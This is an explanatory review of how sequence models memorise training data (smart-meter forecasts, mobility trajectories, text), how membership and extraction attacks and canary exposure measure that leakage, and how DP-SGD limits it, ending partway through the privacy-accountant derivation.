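# Differential privacy as a defence against memorised training data in sequence models, and its cost in accuracy

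## Sequence models, leakage and differential privacy: the background

A sequence model is a machine-learning model that predicts or fills in elements of an ordered series from the other elements. The series can be the words of an email, the electrical activity of a patient's brain or the readings of a household's electricity meter. Companies and researchers train such models on data from many people, and a trained model can retain details of one person's data that others may later recover. Differential privacy (DP) limits this with a mathematical guarantee that caps how much any one protected piece of data, such as a single training example or everything from one person, can change the result of training. DP usually reduces accuracy because DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, limits the influence of each example and adds random noise.

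### Words, forecasts and gaps

Predictive keyboards rely on next-word prediction. Given the words so far, the model outputs a probability for every word that could come next. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, illustrate this with a nursery rhyme: after "Mary had a little", a good model gives "lamb" a high probability and "the" a low one, although "the" is a very common word. Multiplying the step-by-step probabilities gives the probability of a whole text:

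$$\Pr(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

So anyone who can read these outputs can also work out how probable the model makes any sentence they care to test.

A forecasting model takes past measurements and predicts the next ones. An imputation model fills gaps in a series, such as those left by a broken sensor or a lost connection, using the measurements around them. Many models of both kinds output values without probabilities.

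A household smart meter, for example, records consumption every half hour, which gives 48 readings a day and 1,440 in a 30-day month. Taleb, Laurent and Gazeau (2026), in *Uncovering Memorization in Time-Series Imputation Models*, use month-long sequences of such readings from a dataset of 5,567 London households. They hide one day at a time and have the model fill it in.

Developers usually train forecasting models on windows cut from a series, each with a context (the input) and a target (the stretch the model should predict). Suppose an electricity company with half-hourly readings wants to forecast one day from the week before. Each window then holds 336 readings of context and 48 of target, 384 in all. If the company moves the window forward one reading at a time, a 30-day month yields 1,057 windows, and neighbouring ones overlap almost completely. A reading from the middle of the month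 appears in 384 windows, 336 times as context and 48 times as part of the target.

*Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (Johansson, Olsson and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 hourly readings to predict the next 20, and gets 14,881 windows from each household's 15,000 readings. In ordinary training each window counts as one record, so a single household supplies thousands of near-identical records. Forecasting software typically draws some series at random, then some windows from each. *Privacy Amplification by Structured Subsampling for Deep Differentially Private Time Series Forecasting* (Schuchardt, Dalirrooyfard and colleagues, 2025) points out that one sensitive reading can therefore enter the same training step several times, at different positions.

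### Memorisation, general patterns and overfitting

Training adjusts a model's weights, its internal numbers, to reduce a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. A model trained on consumption data from many households should learn the general pattern that consumption rises in the evening and drops at night. If the model also reproduces one family's spike at 3 a.m. on a particular Tuesday, which could not be predicted from the other data, it has memorised that spike.

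Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, make this distinction precise by defining unintended memorisation as the information a model holds about a specific dataset, and generalisation as the information it holds about the process that generated the data. They measure unintended memorisation in bits, as how much the trained model shortens the encoding of a record beyond what a reference model of the general pattern already allows. On this view, a correct output alone is weak evidence of memorisation. A language model may print the value of 2 to the power of 100 because it stored the line or because it can do the arithmetic, and a forecasting model may predict a family's seven o'clock peak because most families have one.

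Overfitting, unlike memorisation, concerns a model's average performance. A model overfits when its error on the training data keeps falling while its error on new data has stopped falling or begun to rise. It can memorise well before that point. Carlini and colleagues added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news, then trained a network far too small to store the whole text. They stopped training when the error on held-out text was lowest. Given the sentence's opening words and the first two to four digits, the network still completed the number. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) states that overfitting is sufficient for memorisation but not necessary. It also cites work linking some memorisation to better performance on rare and unusual examples, which gives a reason to expect that suppressing memorisation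 will reduce accuracy somewhat.

### Three ways a model can leak

Extraction means recovering training data from a model. An attacker might enter a household's readings up to the end of Monday and get back Tuesday's true readings, almost exactly, because the model had memorised them.

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record or person was in the training data. Here the attacker already holds the household's readings and learns that the company trained on them. The harm depends on who is in the dataset. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of definitions in this field, give the example of a model trained on the records of patients with an infectious disease, where membership amounts to a diagnosis. If a model were trained only on customers in arrears, membership would likewise reveal that a household had fallen behind on its payments. Johansson and colleagues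 distinguish attacks on single windows from attacks on users, in which the attacker pools evidence from many windows of one household.

Attribute inference means using a model to work out an unknown property of a person or series. Taleb and colleagues study an attacker who has part of a household's series and wants to know whether and when consumption peaked during a hidden stretch. A peak can show that somebody was at home, or which appliance was running. According to earlier research cited by Johansson and colleagues, detailed consumption data can also reveal a household's employment status.

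An attacker with black-box access can send queries and read the answers but cannot inspect the weights, while one with white-box access has the model itself. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) notes that black-box attacks remain the standard benchmark, partly because attackers are more likely to see only outputs and partly because seeing the weights adds little to their success. A text model's answer may include the probabilities of the possible next words, but the electricity forecaster returns a list of 48 numbers with no indication of confidence. An attacker testing for membership therefore compares those numbers with the true readings and treats an unusually small error as a hint that the household was in the training data. An attacker trying to recover a hidden peak has no true readings to compare with and must largely trust the model's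 output.

### How researchers score attacks

Most membership attacks give each record a score and flag every record whose score passes some threshold. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. Loosening the threshold raises both, and plotting one against the other across all thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises it in one number, the chance that a randomly picked member scores higher than a randomly picked non-member. An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to blind guessing and 1 to perfect separation.

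Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argue that average accuracy is a misleading measure of an attack. They imagine one attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else, and another that is right 50.05% of the time on any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the certain identifications harm anyone. In practice, flagging examples with low loss on an image classifier gave 60% accuracy on an even mix of members and non-members. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack should have been surest, it was right only 48% of the time. The paper therefore recommends reporting the true positive rate at a fixed, very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%.

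The true positive rate depends heavily on the false positive rate at which a paper measures it. Taleb and colleagues fix the false positive rate at 10%, while Johansson and colleagues use 0.1% and 0.01% for single windows, so their results can't be compared directly. For whole users, Johansson and colleagues report the true positive rate at 0% false positives, but each run tests only 20 non-members, too few to establish a false positive rate as low as 0.1%.

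Precision and recall are the other common pair. With TP for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for the cases an attack misses,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Recall is another name for the true positive rate. Precision is the share of the attacker's claims that are correct, and it depends on how many non-members there are. Suppose an attack has a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and there are 1,000 member households. With 1,000 non-members, it correctly flags 100 members and wrongly flags one non-member, a precision of 99%. With 100,000 non-members, it wrongly flags 100 and precision falls to 50%. Carlini and colleagues prefer true and false positive rates in their 2021 paper because an attacker often does not know how common members are. Precision and recall are better suited to attribute inference, where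 precision is the share of inferred peaks that really occurred and recall is the share of real peaks that the attacker found.

Attribute inference also needs a baseline, because an attacker can often guess well without any model. Salem and colleagues recommend the attacker's advantage:

$$\text{advantage}=\frac{\text{success rate}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

If 80% of households have an evening peak, an attacker who always answers "yes" is right 80% of the time. One who reaches 85% with the model's help has an advantage of only 0.25.

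Low scores also need careful interpretation. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, consider a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. Run on 1,000 training records from a model that leaks nothing, it should still flag about one. Three or four flags would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance, and the test could miss a model that exposes a few people in every thousand.

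### Mean absolute error

The basic measure of forecast accuracy is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the predicted and the true values. For a forecast of H readings,

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\lvert y_t-\hat{y}_t\rvert$$

where $y_t$ is the true reading and $\hat{y}_t$ the prediction. If a household used 0.2, 0.3, 1.1 and 0.4 kilowatt-hours in four half-hours and the model predicted 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4, the errors are 0.1, 0, 0.4 and 0, and the MAE is 0.125 kilowatt-hours. Lower is better. Most of the error in this example comes from one badly predicted peak, which the average partly hides.

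The MAE is in the units of the data, so its values are not comparable across datasets. In Johansson and colleagues' experiments, the same type of network had a test MAE of 73.8 on electricity use and 0.000023 on brain signals, but this does not mean it did better on brain signals. Comparing training and test error on one dataset is more useful. On the electricity data, that network's MAE was 65.8 for training households and 73.8 for unseen ones. An attacker can exploit the same kind of gap by computing the error on a single window.

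### The definition of differential privacy

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, first published the definition in 2006, for databases that answer statistical queries. It applies to any randomised procedure M that takes a dataset and produces an output. Here M can be an entire training run and the output the finished weights. Two datasets D and D′ are neighbours if one is a copy of the other with a single record added or removed. In the version that machine learning mostly uses, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

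$$\Pr(M(D)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr(M(D')\in S)+\delta$$

Adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e to the power ε times its original value, plus δ. For example, the set S might contain every model that forecasts a 3 a.m. spike for a certain family. If training with the family's record produces such a model with some probability, training without it must do so with nearly the same probability. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. The probabilities come from randomness in the procedure, such as the added noise, and the guarantee holds regardless of how the data arose or what else an attacker knows.

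Smaller values of ε mean stronger protection. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the output cannot depend on the data, which makes it useless. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 at ε = 1. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide to private training, reports that deep learning practitioners usually accept an ε of 10 or less. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, which is a very loose bound if taken literally.

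δ needs to be tiny because it permits outright failure. A procedure that published each household's complete readings with probability δ, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy the definition even with ε = 0. The guide recommends a δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of records. With 5,567 households as the records and δ = 0.00001, that worst case would expose about 0.06 households on average. According to the guide, common DP methods do not fail in this all-or-nothing way.

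Papers also define neighbouring datasets differently. Some replace a record with a blank one, which gives a guarantee comparable to adding or removing it. Others replace a record with an arbitrary different one, which gives a guarantee roughly twice as strong for the same ε. For time series, Schuchardt and colleagues compare datasets that differ in a limited number of readings within one series. The privacy unit, which defines what counts as a record, is a separate choice. It could be one window or a household's whole history, and the same ε gives a quite different guarantee in each case.

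When the unit is everything a person contributed, the definition compares training with and without that person's data and bounds how different the results can be. The European Data Protection Board's draft anonymisation guidelines of July 2026 describe a similar test for whether an inference relies on someone's data, which compares the outputs produced with and without that person's records. Brännvall and colleagues interpret membership inference as an attempt to distinguish the same two cases. A failed attempt shows only that that particular attack found no difference, whereas the DP bound holds for every attacker.

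## How memorisation in sequence models is measured

A correct output alone is weak evidence of memorisation, so tests need to compare the model's output on a record either with its output on records it did not train on, or with the output of another model that did not train on that record. The meaning of a test result depends largely on how suitable the comparison is.

### Canaries and exposure

Carlini and colleagues built the test that later work starts from in *The Secret Sharer*. A developer picks a sentence format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, draws the digits at random and adds the finished sentence to the training data. This planted sentence is the canary. After training, the developer works out how probable the model makes the canary and every other sentence of the same format. The usual scale is log-perplexity, in bits, where a lower value means a more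 probable sentence:

$$\text{log-perplexity}(x)=-\log_2\Pr(x)$$

In one of their models the canary 281265017 had a log-perplexity of 14.63. The runner-up among the billion candidates, 281265117, differs by one digit and had 18.56, which makes it about 15 times less probable. The canary's rank is its position in this list, and its exposure is

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2\lvert R\rvert-\log_2(\text{rank})$$

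where R is the set of all candidates. For nine digits, R has a billion members and log₂|R| is about 29.9. A canary ranked first therefore has an exposure of about 30 bits. One ranked in the middle, at 500 million, has an exposure of 1 bit, and one ranked last has 0. Someone who guesses in the order of the model's list finds a top-ranked number at the first attempt, instead of after half a billion attempts on average.

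Random digits let us bound the probability that a model ranks the secret highly by luck. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, show that a model that never trained on the secret will rank it in the top k with a probability of at most k/N, provided the secret is drawn uniformly from N candidates and the rest of the training does not depend on the draw. An exposure of 10 bits or more thus has about a one in a thousand chance of arising by accident.

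Ranking a billion candidates is slow, so Carlini and colleagues usually estimate exposure by fitting a smooth curve to the log-perplexities of a sample. These estimates can exceed the true maximum, which is why some of their nine-digit canaries score above 30.

The small network that completed a planted social security number was an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a running summary. It had about 600,000 weights and was trained on the Penn Treebank collection of financial news. Carlini and colleagues used the same set-up to find out when memorisation begins. When they trained on a tenth of the text, exposure reached 3 bits after one pass through the data and 8 bits after three. With a twentieth of the text, exposure peaked at the tenth pass, when the error on held-out text was lowest. Early stopping halts training at that point, so it can't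 prevent this memorisation.

Other standard remedies for overfitting failed too. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced overfitting but left exposure unchanged. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made no statistically significant difference. Cutting each weight from 32 bits to 8 still left the canary ranked first. Smaller batches lowered exposure, though they make training slow. In networks with 200 units per layer, average exposure was 9.0 with batches of 16 examples and 32.5 with batches of 128, at nearly the same accuracy. Private training also reduced exposure, with a loss of accuracy covered later.

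Using a search that follows the most probable digits first, Carlini and colleagues always recovered the nine-digit canary when its estimated exposure was above 33 bits and never when it was below 31. They also trained networks on the emails of Enron employees who had sent real social security or credit card numbers, with one network per person, and recovered three of ten such numbers. One of the three was a social security number with an exposure of 32 bits, but they did not recover a credit card number with an exposure of 36 bits. There are many more possible card numbers, so the same exposure leaves more candidates to try.

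Exposure also depends on how often a sequence is repeated in the training data. In Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing emails, a canary inserted 10,000 times among a billion sequences reached an exposure of only 10 bits, and very rare canaries showed no measurable exposure. Forecasting models trained on overlapping windows process each reading hundreds of times per pass, which is a reason to expect them to memorise more.

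### Why movement data need a different test

In *Secrets Everywhere*, Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) audit models that predict where a person will go next. Each record is a trajectory of 144 locations, showing where one person was every half hour for three days. They argue that the exposure metric does not suit such data.

A random number planted in financial news doesn't help a model predict the news, so a model that ranks that number above all other candidates must have memorised it. But a commuter's route to work is both something a mobility model is supposed to learn and something the commuter may want to keep private. Every trajectory also belongs to a real person, so a score for one planted secret gives little information about the thousands of people in the data.

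A further problem with random alternatives is that they would make every real trajectory look memorised. A trajectory made of random places has its owner crossing the city every half hour, so any reasonable model gives it a low probability.

Kouam and colleagues therefore replace the random alternatives with realistic ones. For each training trajectory, they specify an abstraction, the part of the pattern that a model ought to learn, and collect unseen trajectories that share it as a reference set. A model that has learned only the general pattern should assign the training trajectory about the same probability as its references.

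The location abstraction keeps a person's moves and discards the places:

$$A(T)=(l_2-l_1,\;l_3-l_2,\;\dots,\;l_n-l_{n-1})$$

where $l_i$ is the location at step i. Someone who works from home all day becomes a row of zeros, and so does everyone else who stays in. A model that has learned only that people often stay in has no reason to favour one of these addresses over another.

The anchor-pair abstraction keeps either the home or the workplace, and the typical distance between the two, to test whether the model has linked a particular home to a particular workplace. The segment abstraction keeps everything except one four-hour stretch, to test whether the model has stored what the person did in those hours.

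For locations and anchor pairs, Kouam and colleagues sort all trajectories into 2,000 groups by similarity, because exact matches are too rare. The most central trajectory of each group goes into the training set and the others become its references. If a group has fewer than 100 references, the researchers add the nearest trajectories from neighbouring groups. For segments, they build 300 variants of the person's own trajectory by inserting the same hours from another day, shuffling the order of the places, or leaving the person in one place throughout.

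They then add two scores to exposure. With L(T) as the negative of the log-perplexity, so that higher means more probable, and R(T) as the reference set,

$$\text{preference}(T)=\frac{\text{rank}(T)}{\lvert R(T)\rvert},\qquad \text{magnitude}(T)=L(T)-\text{mean of }L\text{ over }R(T)$$

A preference of 0.05 puts the trajectory in the top 5% of its set. A positive magnitude means the model assigns the trajectory a higher probability than the average reference.

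The stated reason for using preference is that the highest possible exposure depends on the size of the reference set, ranging from 6.6 bits for 100 trajectories to 17.1 bits for 144,891. Preference is 2 to the power of minus exposure, so it puts people in the same order and adds no information, though it is easier to read and to average. Magnitude adds information because it measures how far ahead a trajectory is as well as its position. However, it does not compare well across models, whose average magnitudes on one dataset range from 0.47 to 469.

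### Results of the mobility audit

The audit uses mobile phone records from Shanghai and Shenzhen and YJMob100K, a dataset of app-based location data from a Japanese city. Kouam and colleagues train seven model variants on 2,000 trajectories at a time. The variants range from a Markov chain, which predicts the next place from the last two, to networks that combine a person's recent and long-term habits. The main results come from a simple LSTM with the location abstraction.

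| Dataset | Distinct locations | Correct next-location predictions | Median exposure (bits) | Positive magnitude | In top tenth of reference set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 965 | 89.7% | 4.19 | 99.4% | 67% |
| Shanghai | 2,939 | 73.2% | 1.79 | 87.1% | 21.8% |
| YJMob100K | 30,785 | 18.2% | 5.64 | 99.95% | 88.9% |

If the training trajectories were random members of their sets and training had no effect, about 10% would land in the top tenth and the median exposure would be about 1 bit. The Shanghai dataset is at roughly twice the chance level, and the other two are far above it. Held-out error was still falling when training ended, so overfitting in the usual sense does not explain the results.

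Measured memorisation depends considerably on the choice of abstraction. In Shenzhen the same LSTM gave weaker signals for anchor pairs, and for segments most preference values lay between 0.6 and 1, so the model usually gave the invented variants a higher probability than the real ones. A few segments still had exposures above 5 bits, mostly in the early morning and late evening, when people travel or go out.

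Small models were no safer than large ones. On the Shenzhen data, Graph-Flashback had the highest average exposure, 5.07 bits, although it had only ten hidden units and predicted just 32% of next locations correctly. LSTPM, a much larger network, had the lowest, 2.31 bits, and predicted 86.5% correctly. Even the Markov chain averaged 2.82 bits, more than LSTPM.

Kouam and colleagues sorted the Shenzhen trajectories into three profiles and found the strongest signs of memorisation in people with regular habits. These "routiners", 9.5% of the total, repeat a few places and mostly had preferences below 0.1. "Scouters", 25.2%, keep visiting new places and showed much weaker signs. Everyone else fell in between. Across all three datasets, memorisation rose with the time people spent in one place and with how often they returned to places they had already visited.

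Unusual people can be exposed too, though an audit that looked only for unusual data would miss the routiners. In Shenzhen, people who ranged over the widest areas scored higher than those in the middle, but this did not hold in every dataset. In YJMob100K, where most people's movements vary widely, nearly everyone scored high. Kouam and colleagues suggest that the model finds few shared patterns there and stores individual trajectories instead. For language models, the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes results from 400 trained models, which mostly memorised unconventional texts, such as tables, text in capitals and text in several languages.

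The audit also tests whether memorised trajectories are easier to recover. In one simulated attack, the attacker knows the first 6, 12 or 24 hours and searches for the rest, keeping the five most probable continuations at each step. In another, the attacker knows a person's home and looks for the workplace. In the Shanghai data, both attacks worked better on people with higher magnitudes. The link was weaker in Shenzhen and YJMob100K, and for workplaces it nearly disappeared in some cases. Some trajectories are easy to recover because they are repetitive. If someone repeats the same day three times, the first day is enough to predict the rest. Neither attack has a comparison group of people outside the training data, so the results do not show how much of the recovery depends on memorisation.

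Kouam and colleagues also report that accuracy tends to be poor on the reference sets of trajectories with high magnitudes, and conclude that memorisation harms usefulness. Part of this link is arithmetic, because when a model predicts the references badly, their average probability falls, which both lowers accuracy and raises magnitude.

Finally, they ran the original canary test, planting one trajectory of random places in the training data and comparing it with 10,000 others. The canary's exposure did not track the scores of real people. It was near the bottom of their range for LSTPM and well above most of them for the simple LSTM. Some of this mismatch may be chance, since each model had only one canary, and Carlini and colleagues suggest planting several. Still, there is little reason to expect the exposure of a random trajectory to match that of a real person's.

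### Memorisation and ordinary predictability

A reference set removes some of the effect of a person's predictable routine. The location abstraction compares people who stay at home with others who stay at home, so staying at home can't by itself explain a high rank. A high rank could still have explanations other than memorisation.

A high score may reflect a place's popularity rather than memorisation. If many people in the training data live near a certain phone mast, the model will favour a person's trajectory there whether or not it trained on that person's data. Kouam and colleagues leave separating popular places from personal ones to future work. The problem is probably greatest in Shenzhen, where 2,000 training trajectories share 965 masts. YJMob100K has 30,785 locations, and many of them may occur in only one person's training data. High scores there are more convincing, because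 the model can only have learned to favour such a place from that person's data.

The audit's choice of training trajectories is also a concern, because each is the most central member of its group, and typical movements tend to be more probable under any model. The known error rate that Zhang and colleagues prove for canaries requires a random draw, which the audit did not use, so the 10% chance level is only a rough guide. Shanghai's 21.8% is close enough to 10% that the selection of typical trajectories might explain much of the difference, but this selection seems unlikely to explain 88.9%.

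The segment test handles predictability differently, by comparing a person's real movements with variants that reuse the same person's places. Its low scores might mean that the location results mostly reflect familiar places and habits, with little memory of exact sequences, but they could also come from how the variants are built. A model that has memorised a person's places, including exactly where they live, makes the variants more probable too, so it can still score low. Some variants also leave the person in one spot for four hours, which is easier to predict than real movement.

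*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) offers a more direct comparison. It defines the memorisation of a record x as the difference between how well models perform on x when they trained on it and when they did not:

$$\text{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}[\text{performance on }x\mid x\text{ in training}]-\mathbb{E}[\text{performance on }x\mid x\text{ not in training}]$$

Ordinary predictability raises both terms and cancels out. Differential privacy bounds a similar difference for every possible record, instead of averaging over training runs.

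Kouam and colleagues trained no such control models. They could train a second LSTM without a given trajectory and compute that trajectory's rank again in the same reference set. If the share of trajectories in the top tenth then fell from 67% to around 10%, the Shenzhen result would be due to memorisation. If the share stayed near 60%, the result would be mostly due to predictability. The check should take little compute, because the models are small and train on only 2,000 trajectories, and one model could leave out many trajectories at once.

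Research on text suggests that correcting for common continuations can greatly reduce the number of passages counted as memorised. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, examine passages that a language model continues correctly with high probability, which many papers count as memorised. They divide the probability of the continuation after its true opening by its average probability after thousands of unrelated openings. A name like "John Doe" scores low, because a model may produce it after many openings. For the largest models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the supposedly memorised passages were common continuations. The score only approximates counterfactual memorisation, with which it had a correlation of 0.71 across 50 passages. A similar ratio for movement data could help to filter out popular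 places.

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) describes a similar problem in models of patient records, where useful clinical knowledge can look much like memorised data about one patient, and proposes tests to tell the two apart.

Reference sets can work reasonably well where researchers can check them. In *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) use similar unseen images, or neighbours, in place of models trained without the target image. This relies on the model's score changing smoothly between similar examples. Memorisation of the target also raises the scores of neighbours that are too close to it, and neighbours that are too distant no longer represent the target.

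The researchers knew which images each model had trained on, so they could count each method's errors. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, their best method identified 85% of the training images in a standard dataset, compared with 97% for an attack with reference models and 23% for a single threshold on the loss. Their best method used an early snapshot of the model, which an outside attacker would rarely have. The comparison supports the general idea behind the mobility audit, but nobody has run the same check on trajectories.

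### Using correlations within a sequence

The likelihood-ratio attack that Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2021 controls for how hard a record is to predict. The auditor trains many reference models, some with the target record and some without, and fits a bell curve to the record's losses in each group. The auditor then checks which curve better fits the record's loss under the model being audited. Because the record is the same throughout, its ordinary difficulty affects both curves.

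For a sentence, the simplest version averages the losses on all the tokens (words or parts of words) into one number. Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models*, point out that this discards information. Losses on neighbouring tokens tend to rise and fall together from one reference model to the next. Three low losses in a row may then amount to one piece of evidence instead of three, while one low loss among neighbours that would normally move with it may be more telling. They keep the whole list of losses s and compare

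$$\frac{\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{s}\mid\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{in}},\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{s}\mid\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{out}},\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_{\text{out}})}$$

where each μ is a list of average losses, one per token, and each Σ is a table of how the losses vary together. "In" and "out" refer to reference models trained with and without the sentence. A sequence of 128 tokens has 8,256 such variances and covariances, far too many to estimate reliably from a few dozen models. Rossi and colleagues therefore pull the estimated correlations towards zero, by an amount that depends on the data, and use one shared table for both groups.

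The tests used conversations, with 64 models of each type and 10,000 test sequences, each of which was in the training data of half the models. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the averaged version found 0.01% of the ordinary sentences in an LSTM's training data, which is no better than chance. The version with correlations found 0.87%, which is 87 times as many but still misses more than 99% of them. For Pythia 1b, a language model with a billion weights that was further trained on the same conversations, the averaged version found 2.72% and the version with correlations found 18.81%.

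A simpler version that kept each token's loss but ignored the correlations sometimes did better. Its result was slightly higher on Pythia, at 20.72%, and on sequences of random tokens in the LSTM it found 95% of members, against 31% for the version with correlations. Rossi and colleagues explain that when losses are nearly independent, estimating their correlations mainly adds error. At a false positive rate of 0.1% on these random sequences, the version with correlations also found fewer members than the plain average, 71% against 93%, although they write that accounting for correlations never truly hurts.

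The method might suit time series, where forecasting errors at neighbouring time steps are often correlated too, but Rossi and colleagues tested only text and images. On images, all versions were close to chance at the strictest error rates. The number of reference models also limits what an auditor can gain. On Pythia, with fewer than 16 reference models, averaging the losses and sharing one variance between the two groups worked slightly better than the more elaborate versions. Versions that averaged the losses stopped improving at about 32 models, while those that kept the individual losses kept improving as Rossi and colleagues added more, up to 484.

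## How private training limits the influence of one record

The definition of differential privacy sets a condition on training but leaves open how to meet it. Dwork and colleagues published a basic method along with the definition in 2006. The method is to calculate the most one record can change the true answer to a query (the sensitivity), then add random noise on that scale. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues turned this into a practical way to train neural networks in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). Their method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), limits each record's influence at every training step and masks it with noise. Adding noise only to the finished weights would be simpler, but there is generally no useful limit on how much one record can change them, and enough noise for the worst case would ruin the model.

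### One training step

Ordinary training computes a gradient for each record. The gradient is a list with one number per weight, showing how the loss on that record would change if the weight changed. The training program averages the gradients of a small batch of records and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. DP-SGD keeps this scheme but combines the gradients differently:

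1. Sample a batch. Each of the N records enters it with the same small probability q, independently of the others, so a batch holds qN records on average.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to norm C. The norm is the gradient's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A gradient longer than C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction, while a shorter one stays as it is.
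4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add random noise to every entry of the sum, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σC.
6. Divide by the expected batch size and update the weights.

In symbols, with θ for the weights, η for the learning rate, B for the batch and g for a record's gradient,

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{qN}\left(\sum_{i\in B_t} g_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

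Suppose an electricity company trains on 10,000 windows with q = 0.01, so a batch holds about 100, and sets C = 1 and σ = 4. For simplicity, the model has only two weights, one for the evening rise in consumption and one for a spike at 3 a.m. In one batch, 99 ordinary windows each have the gradient (0.5, 0). The hundredth is the only window with a spike, and its gradient is (0, 10), ten times the cap.

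| | Evening weight | 3 a.m. weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average gradient in ordinary training | 0.495 | 0.1 |
| Average gradient after clipping | 0.495 | 0.01 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Clipping cuts the unusual window's influence to a tenth, which is a quarter of the typical noise. The evening pattern's influence is about 12 times the noise because 99 windows push the model in the same direction. The noise also hides patterns that only a few records share, which is partly why private training reduces accuracy.

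Ordinary training does not cap a record's gradient. A record that the model predicts badly tends to have a large gradient, so unusual records often change the weights most. In this example, no other record offsets the change to the 3 a.m. weight. As the model learns the evening rise, the gradients of the ordinary windows shrink. The unusual window's gradient stays large until the model fits the spike, and every pass through the data applies it again.

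Private training needs both clipping and noise. If gradients were only clipped, someone who knew the other 99 windows could subtract their gradients and recover the remaining 0.01. Noise hides that remainder, but without clipping no fixed amount would be enough, because a gradient can be arbitrarily large. Clipping fixes the sensitivity of the sum at C, and the noise is scaled in proportion to C.

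The cap has to apply to each record separately. Many developers already clip gradients to keep training stable, but Abadi and colleagues note that they can usually clip after averaging. In the example, the average gradient has a norm of about 0.5, so a cap of 1 on the average would change nothing and the spike would keep its full effect. Computing a gradient for every record takes time. When Carlini and colleagues trained their small text model privately, their early implementation ran 10 to 100 times slower than ordinary training.

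If C is too low, the average of the clipped gradients may point in quite a different direction from the true average, but raising C increases the noise. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median norm of the unclipped gradients over the course of training. This shortens about half of all gradients, so it affects many ordinary records too.

### Random batches, many steps and the privacy accountant

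In the worst case for one step, the attacker knows that the record would be in the batch if it was in the data at all. The record moves the sum by at most C, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4C, so the attacker has to tell a bell curve from the same curve shifted by a quarter of its standard deviation. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) gives an ε of 0.93 at δ = 0.00001 for this shift, so the record's presence can raise the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 2.5, plus δ.

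Random batches reduce this factor considerably. With q = 0.01 the record is absent from 99% of batches, and the attacker does not know which ones. Let P₁ be the probability of some outcome when the record is in the batch and P₀ the probability when it is not. Since P₁ is at most e^ε P₀ + δ,

$$(1-q)P_0+qP_1\le\bigl(1+q(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\bigr)P_0+q\delta$$

The factor for one step falls from 2.5 to about 1.015. This reduction, called amplification by subsampling, depends on keeping secret which records are in each batch.

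Training repeats the step thousands of times, and each step leaks a little more information. The simplest composition rule adds up the ε values. Over 10,000 steps (100 passes through the company's data), that gives an ε of about 152, which is too large to be a meaningful guarantee. The rule is far too pessimistic because it assumes that the noise turns out as badly as possible for the record at every step. The noise makes the record's presence look more likely at some steps and less likely at others. Much of this cancels out, so the total ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

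A privacy accountant is software that keeps track of this total. The one that Abadi and colleagues introduced, the moments accountant, works with the privacy loss of an output o,

$$c(o)=\ln\frac{\Pr(M(D)=o)}{\Pr(M(D')=o)}$$

which is positive when the output is more probable with the record than without it. For a range of values of λ, the accountant computes

$$\alpha(\lambda)=\ln\mathbb E\bigl[e^{\lambda c(o)}\bigr]$$

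for each step. A higher λ gives more weight to the rare outputs with a large loss. The α values of successive steps simply add up, and the total converts back into the usual terms through

$$\delta=\min_\lambda\, e^{\alpha_{\text{total}}(\lambda)-\lambda\varepsilon}$$

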